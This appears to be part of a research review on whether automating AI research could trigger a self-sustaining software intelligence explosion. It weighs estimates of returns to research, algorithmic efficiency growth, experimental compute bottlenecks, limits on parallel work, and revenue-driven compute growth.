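Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, the latter because staff numbers and compute at frontier developers have each grown at about that pace. They use 6.5 for c, which is the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in training compute.

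The remaining factor, e, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than about 17 per cent (15 per cent in logarithmic terms, which suit compounding growth). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 17 per cent.

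Nobody has measured e directly. Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from Claude. They compare this with February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new and studies had found no clear uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56. For the product to reach one, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

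Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey very likely overstates the uplift, and the respondents were rating a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift also measures only what AI does for people's work, which is one input to research among several. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of the cost roughly equals its elasticity. If researchers then became four times as productive but had the same compute for experiments, total research effort would rise only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

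A calculation based on the research budget gives an even lower figure. An extra index point has the same effect as about 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute, in logarithmic terms, so it raises research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, that share would have to be at least half. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI's share was about 1 per cent in August 2026. However, the method assumes that developers already run as many agents as is worthwhile. OpenAI's use of agents was doubling roughly every month, which suggests that its staff had been using too few.

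The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 17 per cent per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think e is increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing

The threefold growth rate in this calculation comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before the first reasoning models.

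Anson Ho, who led that work, now thinks the true rate is higher. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, Ho estimated it at about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Most estimates rest on a few models whose training compute outsiders had to guess.

Cunningham and colleagues do not calculate what the higher rate would imply, but it follows from their formula. In the table, research effort still grows threefold a year and the slope of the index is still 6.5.

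| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per index point | Rise needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% | 49-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% | 2-fold |

If efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year and research effort really has risen fourfold over 16 points, the loop is already sustaining itself. But if research effort has risen by only 3 per cent per point, as in the example with salaries, even fiftyfold yearly growth in efficiency is too slow. A higher growth rate therefore shows that the loop is sustaining itself only if the reported uplift is also close to accurate.

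The index's recent rise corresponds to almost ninefold yearly growth in effective compute, which provides a rough check on the growth rate. If training compute tripled each year, algorithmic efficiency also roughly tripled. If training compute hardly grew, as Ho observed of the previous year, nearly all of the gain came from efficiency.

Research effort may have grown faster too, now that developers run many agents. If it grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, tenfold growth in efficiency would give a return of 1.4 and a threshold of 11 per cent, again above the survey's 9 per cent. A fair estimate should use growth rates from the same years for both.

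A deeper problem is that some of the measured progress may have depended on ever larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to see how much compute each change saved. With 10¹⁵ operations, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient as the LSTM. They attribute 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data.

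Developers may therefore have gained a great deal of "algorithmic" efficiency by applying two known ideas at ever larger scales, which they could not repeat on a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates from these results that changes equally helpful at every scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023.

The experiments are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. The largest used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the results for 2023 rely on extrapolating the trend by another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements in post-training. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. People or AI systems with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that work well at that scale. Ho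 weighs the faster growth rate against the dependence on scale and now considers a self-sustaining software loop less likely, but still possible.

### After AI takes over all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable answer in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by considering a later stage of automation. They assume that AI can already do every task in AI research, and ask what happens if the number of chips stays fixed.

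When AI research is fully automated, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The factors e and c then multiply to one, so progress speeds up whenever the return to research is above one.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two such researchers. The table shows their two cases.

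| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed, slowing case | Months taken | Papers needed, accelerating case | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number of researchers exactly doubles. In the accelerating case, the times add up to eight months, by which point the calculated efficiency is infinite.

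Eth and Davidson estimated the real return mainly from Epoch AI studies that compared software progress in a field with growth in the number of people working on it. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They gave most weight to image recognition, which had a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

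Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. Counting improvements in post-training and in the speed of running models, as well as in training, might double the return. Counting new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4, but they lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because past researchers got more compute every year, and researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. On balance, they thought a self-sustaining acceleration was "at least decently likely" after full automation if nobody acted to prevent it.

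Like Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson put the return to research near one or somewhat above it. They differ mostly over how much of an efficiency gain becomes extra research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 56 per cent for today's mixture of people and AI, on generous assumptions, while Eth and Davidson assume 100 per cent because AI does all the work. A loop that is too weak now could therefore become strong enough through automation alone, even if ideas became no easier to find.

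The estimates of the return are open to doubt. Erdil and colleagues caution that a count of researchers leaves out the growing compute used for experiments. If extra chips produced part of the progress, the researchers' own return was lower than estimated. The estimates also depend on which people are counted, because a faster-growing count gives a lower return. For example, the number of people working on the leading chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs worldwide.

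A return below one would still allow rapid progress for a while. If the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month and the return is 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making software about thirty times as efficient in ten months. With a return of 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

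The condition includes only the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms. A company's AI could get better at these ever faster while its broad capabilities, which make it useful to a hospital or a law firm, improved at the usual pace. Software engineering and mathematics might then advance very quickly while most other work did not.

The gap might close if the narrow system found a method that was useful more widely. For example, an AI built to score well on optimisation tasks could discover how to make models learn from a few examples during use. That would immediately benefit hospitals and law firms.

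An acceleration in narrow capabilities could also stall. AI will probably help most with work whose results it can check with little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster. It will help less with designing new architectures, whose merits may appear only after a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting an algorithm into two parts, only one of which AI can improve.

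Suppose that a training run uses 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two parts, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the compute needed for that part three times in a row, the total falls to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. Each halving improves that part by the same proportion, but the gains in overall efficiency are 33 per cent, 20 per cent and 11 per cent, and the total can never fall below 50. If the halvings come faster and faster, an observer might see overall progress speed up at first and wrongly expect the acceleration to continue. Progress would pick up again only when AI learned to improve the other part as well.

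Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second loop, which their calibration leaves out. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed to run a finished model, so a developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and some of those can look for further reductions. Because the effects of the two loops add up, they might together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

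### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper focuses on the compute needed to run AI researchers. Jones's model adds all research labour together, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks progress in both capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

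Progress in efficiency alone runs into the tasks that only people can do. In the model, a fixed human staff limits total research to

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 and half of the tasks automated, even unlimited compute would raise research only about sixfold.

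Progress in capability alone cannot sustain the acceleration either, but for a different reason. If a developer employs 1,000 people and its chips can do the work of another 1,000, it never gets more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work. Making AI able to do a wider range of tasks only divides the same chips among them. Both kinds of progress must therefore be fast enough, which Tadepalli expresses as each having a return to research above one.

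The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, giving half the weight to the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Staff at frontier developers grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

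The estimate of the capability return is less direct, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging from how long people took to complete METR's tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that remained for people. Slightly less than half of the growth came from software and the rest from more compute, so only the software share counts when the stock of chips is fixed. The resulting estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

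Both central values are above one, but a fall of about 6 per cent in the efficiency return would stop the acceleration. Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges reflect old and noisy data.

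The most useful thing to measure would be the growth rate of efficiency. Knowing its true value would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues is sensitive to a similar growth rate, although they measure the efficiency of training and Tadepalli mainly measures the efficiency of running a model.

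Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, a need that could make an acceleration harder to sustain. It treats AI that does a task better than the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency. Because the model assumes that some tasks always remain for people, it cannot describe the fully automated research that Eth and Davidson have in mind.

### The time each round takes

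All of these models treat progress as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a developer has to find a better method, test it and often train a new model before the improvement can help with further research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If every cycle of improvement takes the same amount of time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, because only a limited number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Capability can become infinite only if the cycles keep getting shorter and their lengths add up to a finite total, as in Eth and Davidson's accelerating case. They suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. For instance, a thirtyfold gain could allow developers to train a model with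 ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that no algorithm can lower, and thinks accelerating progress would probably end at about that point.

Even with a minimum cycle time, capability could still grow enormously. Suppose that each cycle takes three months and raises capability by the square of its current level. Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million within a year. The continuous version of the same equation would reach infinity after six weeks.

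## Whether a shortage of experimental compute stops the software loop

An AI researcher that thinks of a better training method usually has to test it with a trial run on chips. If a developer could run a million AI researchers but had no more chips than before, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments. This is probably the most serious objection to the software loop. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and Eth and Davidson allowed for them only by lowering one estimate. How strong the objection is depends on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

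### The ceiling on research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort, F, with a formula that economists often use for factories:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer will use σ per cent more compute per researcher.

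Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and F can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, this ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about five times the original effort at an elasticity of 0.7 and twice the original effort at 0.5. The table shows the effort for several elasticities, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
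|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no limit |

Equal weights may overstate labour's share. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute takes 59 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's research budget. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5.

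Progress also can't keep accelerating if effort has a ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort can no longer rise. If the return to research is one and no work is duplicated, the growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles at constant effort. A fivefold increase in effort would then make progress five times faster at first, but progress would return to its original pace once efficiency had risen fivefold. Whitfill and Wu find that when the elasticity is below one, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed human staff could have produced an acceleration without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

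At an elasticity of exactly one there is no ceiling, but extra researchers still contribute less than they would if research needed no compute. The return to research multiplied by labour's weight must exceed one, so if that weight is a third, the return must exceed three. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, which are all too low. Of the growth rates for algorithmic efficiency considered earlier, only fiftyfold a year would give a high enough return.

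### What four developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the companies' response should show how readily they replace one with the other.

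The simpler version of the calculation uses researchers and raw compute as inputs. The companies increased their compute per employee by much more than the change in relative prices, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Researchers and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the software loop.

The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. If researchers can learn the same thing from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each computation became cheaper. Yet the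 companies kept shifting their spending towards compute, as they would if researchers were of little use without such experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

The two results have opposite implications, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, the ratio a press report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the version with near-frontier experiments, because it fixes the number of those experiments in advance. The ratio is also doubtful, because most of what OpenAI counted as training spending probably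 paid for research too.

The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The result for raw compute also depends on the data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, unlike the other estimates for raw compute. With equal weights, it would imply a ceiling of about 330 times the original effort.

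There is one statistical reason to distrust the version with raw compute. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have changed the estimate only a little, but it changed the estimate enormously. The version with near-frontier experiments could also be wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson argued against the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had taken an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that the loop would stop before efficiency improved tenfold.

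Davidson objects that economists usually estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. In the table above, the rows are almost the same with twice the researchers, but differ by a factor of almost 18 with a hundred times as many. A formula that fits past data from factories may therefore be badly wrong about a developer that suddenly has a million AI researchers. Economic estimates of the elasticity run from about 0.45 to 0.87, with ceilings from 2 to 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten implausible, because unlimited researchers could find so many ways to get more from the same chips.

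One of these is to run smaller experiments. If each experiment used a thousandth of the compute, AI researchers could run a thousand times as many, provided the results still held for large models. But each reduction in size raises the number of experiments only once, so to keep the loop going, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

Researchers can also choose their experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. AI systems seem to be improving at this. *TasteVal* (2026) finds that, among recent models, the value they get from a given amount of experimental compute doubles with every 4.6-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A sceptic can reply that better choices help only until every experiment is well chosen, after which progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

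More efficient code would also let developers run more experiments on the same chips. But if training runs use 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's rated speed, as Denain and Wu assumed, even perfect code could make them only three to seven times faster.

Better algorithms could keep the shortage of experiments from weakening the loop at all. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. Both inputs to the formula double, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them.

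This argument fails if experiments must stay close in size to the largest training runs. A more efficient method lets the developer train a more capable frontier model on the same chips, but an experiment at a hundredth of that scale still uses a hundredth of the compute, so the developer can run only as many of these experiments as before.

Davidson answers that this number has already fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection but a less convincing one against weaker forms, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years, and some of the measured progress may have come from the larger training runs themselves.

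The formula also counts researchers but ignores how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a developer were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but researcher quality matters because AI systems that do research may improve in quality as well as in number.

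Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would not hold back the loop much in its early stages. In that range, a thousand times as much labour would multiply research effort by only 10 to 32, so even a mild shortage would matter quite soon. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute rises a hundred-thousandfold within a year without new hardware. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15 per cent, mainly because Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint.

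### Methods that work only at large scale

The case for smaller experiments depends on whether their results carry over to large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas may work only at large scale. For example, training a model as weak as GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason step by step, would probably have been a waste of time.

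Small experiments can lead to expensive mistakes, as Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice shows. They based their rule for dividing compute between model size and data partly on models that were too small. The error mattered little at the scales they tested, but it wasted more compute as developers applied the rule to larger runs. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team draws a similar lesson from past advances, reporting that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

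The most detailed measurements come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which used models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate design changes and estimated that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but with all the changes together it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Improvements can overlap, so combining gains from separately tested ideas exaggerates progress, even before accounting for scale.

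The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, but most later improvements to the transformer saved roughly the same proportion at every size. The researchers extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical compute budget for 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
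| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

At 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic progress might be only 20-fold. A developer that had never increased its compute would have seen very little of the total progress.

These results also suggest that small experiments can be more informative than the objection implies. The widening gap between transformers and LSTMs was visible in runs of no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, and a developer could do a hundred million of those with the computing used for one recent frontier run. An AI system doing research might have recognised the transformer's promise from these small runs if it had looked at how quickly each design improves with scale, and not just at which was ahead. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which designs to compare, and transformers were well ahead even in the smallest runs. The same test could miss a method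 that helps only in very large runs.

### What happens when training compute stops growing

Even if AI researchers could identify every good idea in advance, past rates of algorithmic progress may overstate how fast algorithms would improve on a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the increase in capability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. If an old idea becomes more useful at larger scales, they therefore count the extra benefit as new progress.

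This can be misleading. A developer might keep using the same modern transformer design without improving it, but train it with 4.1 times as much compute each year, the historical average for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency would appear to rise by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer.

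An observer who used LSTMs as the standard would conclude that effective compute was growing 6.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing growth of 63 per cent a year. If the developer then stopped adding compute, the observer would expect algorithmic progress to continue as before, but it would stop immediately and the model's capability would stagnate.

Past progress also came from new ideas, so progress would slow on a fixed amount of compute but not stop. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the gains from 2017 to 2025 with the gains that would have been possible at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. The actual gain was 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year, compared with 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, at constant compute. Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the switch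 to transformers. With research effort tripling each year, growth of 1.9-fold a year gives a return to research of about 0.6, well below the level needed for Eth and Davidson's argument.

These totals are uncertain. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a 6,930-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about twice the figure in the revised paper. The total is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with compute, and few researchers have studied how to scale them well. But the study may underestimate the role of scale, because it counts mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Other researchers have estimated sevenfold and twentyfold gains that grow with compute.

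Better data might avoid the problem, but some data improvements may also depend on scale. According to one paper that Forethought cites, filtering out poor text helps small training runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Scale-dependence could even help the software loop if the loop began after a developer had greatly expanded its compute. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, the developer may have many untried ideas within reach, and the acceleration could go further than past progress at constant compute would suggest. The datacentres under construction could therefore affect the software loop later, even if the loop itself required no new chips. The supply of untried ideas would still be limited, and nobody knows how large it is.

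### Many researchers working at once

Even with enough compute, a million AI researchers could be held back by the need to do some work in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that in the usual models, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at the same time. But a robot factory, for example, could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team, because they would have to propose changes, make them, test them and then start again from the results.

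AI research has similar sequences. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a run can take three months or more. If an improvement needed four such runs one after another, it would take a developer at least a year, however many researchers and chips it had. Faster chips or shorter experiments would reduce that time. A developer can also keep training one model instead of starting again each time, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can improve the model.

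The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, because making the same discovery twice adds nothing. This is harder for copies of a single AI model, which tend to produce similar ideas. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same information and share their code and results immediately. This could make much larger teams useful, but the gain would come only once, and later progress would depend on improving the tools for dividing up the work.

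Suppose a developer's tools allow 10,000 AI researchers to work together productively, but its chips can run a million. The other 990,000 add almost nothing. If better algorithms then double the number the chips can run, research speeds up only if the limit of 10,000 also rises.

Trammell distinguishes three outcomes. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models still apply. If it rises more slowly, but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to support steady growth, automation can speed up progress but not keep it accelerating. There are hardly any measurements to show which outcome is most likely.

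### Experiments that could settle the question

The effects of labour and compute are hard to separate in data on past spending, because developers increased both at the same time. To vary them independently, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Since this would be expensive with human researchers, they suggest using AI labour instead. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Whitfill and Wu also plan to run randomised trials.

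Outsiders would probably learn more from the survey about the relative importance of labour and compute than about the ceiling. As the earlier table shows, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58. A manager is unlikely to guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With a hundred times as many researchers, effort would double at the lower elasticity and rise to 35 times its original level at the higher one. No developer could hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many AI agents on a small problem while limiting the chips they use for experiments.

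Trammell proposes a similar test for the limits on parallel work. Increasingly large groups of AI agents would each have the same amount of time to try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period matters because, in a longer test, the groups would also slow down as they used up the easy ideas.

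To find out how much depends on scale, researchers would have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons with far larger models, and include improvements in data and in later stages of training. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often methods that succeed in small runs still work in large ones, which cannot be answered with a result for NanoGPT. Testing a method at the frontier takes about as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a handful of companies could do it, and they would have to divert some compute from their own models.

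## Self-improvement through revenue, better chips and more factories

A shortage of chips for experiments can stop the software loop only while the stock of chips stays fixed, and developers add chips all the time. Revenue from better AI helps pay for them, and AI has begun to help design them and might eventually help build the factories that make them. These routes all take longer than improving an algorithm, but they ease the shortage that most threatens the software loop.

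### Adding money to the software loop

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to a developer that spends a growing budget on more compute. Leaving data aside, and measuring research effort as before, the condition becomes

(λ/β) × e × c + b × c + (λ/β) × s × b × c > 1

The first term is the software loop, with the same three quantities as before. Here b is the elasticity of the developer's budget with respect to capability, and s is the share of research effort that comes from compute. In the second term, a better model brings in money that buys a larger training run. In the third, the money buys experiments and research agents, which lead to better algorithms. Because the terms are added together, a software loop that is too weak to cause an acceleration by itself can still contribute to one.

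The second term involves no new algorithms. With c at 6.5, it exceeds one if b is above 0.15, meaning that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the budget by more than about 15 per cent (in logarithmic terms). Doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points, so the resulting model must more than double the budget. If it does, the developer could grow faster and faster just by buying chips.

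At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the threshold corresponds to a budget growing 8.6-fold a year. The table compares this with developers' revenue growth. The threefold rate is the typical figure that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI. The other rates come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which leaves Google's Gemini out of its totals.

| Revenue | Growth per year | Rise per index point | Effect of doubling training compute |
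|---|---|---|---|
| Typical developer | 3-fold | 7.8% | 1.4 times the revenue |
| Frontier developers, 2025 | 4.7-fold | 11.1% | 1.6 times |
| Frontier developers, early 2026 | 8-fold (annualised) | 14.9% | 1.95 times |
| Anthropic, longer-term trend | 10-fold | 16.4% | 2.1 times |
| Threshold | 8.6-fold | 15.4% | 2 times |

By this measure, the second term was close to one in early 2026. The whole condition is easier to meet because it adds two other terms. With threefold revenue growth, the second term is 0.51. The third is 0.34 if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort. The software loop adds 0.56, based on Anthropic's staff survey, which brings the total to 1.41. With the much lower estimate of 3 per cent more research effort per point, the total is still 1.04.

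Growth in the compute of chips sold has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. If the calculations above were right, that growth would be speeding up, because a self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. The likely mistake is to assume that better models caused all the growth in revenue and that this growth bought a proportional amount of compute.

### Why revenue growth overstates the loop

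Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment, rather than revenue, pays for most of what developers spend. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, $3 billion from customers and $7 billion from investors. If its revenue triples and its investors contribute the same amount, its budget rises only 1.6-fold. Better models may persuade investors to contribute more. But investors are paying for profits they expect later, so they can invest years before a capability exists or stop while models are still improving.

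Some of the growth also comes from developers taking customers from one another. When a customer switches, the new developer can buy more chips and the old one fewer. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year, according to Todd, and the combined rate rose because the faster-growing Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it could no longer gain much market share. There is now a partial answer in its accounts, which show that revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.6-fold a year. Revenue also grows as businesses learn to use models they already have, which would continue for a while even if models stopped improving.

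The third problem is the price of compute. A single developer can buy more chips without changing the price much, but when all developers buy more, the price rises. Todd reports that compute had been getting about 30 per cent cheaper each year until early 2026, when rental prices rose by 30 per cent in four months. If prices kept rising at that rate for a year, they would more than double, and a developer with eight times the money could rent only 3.6 times the compute.

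Prices could rise much further. Todd estimates that an H100, which rented for about $2 an hour at the time, can run about ten AI workers with the abilities of GPT-5. If each became as useful as a human office worker, competition for chips might push the rent towards $50 an hour. Most of developers' extra revenue would then go to the owners of existing chips. High prices would also encourage manufacturers to expand, but the time needed to build factories would still limit the revenue loop.

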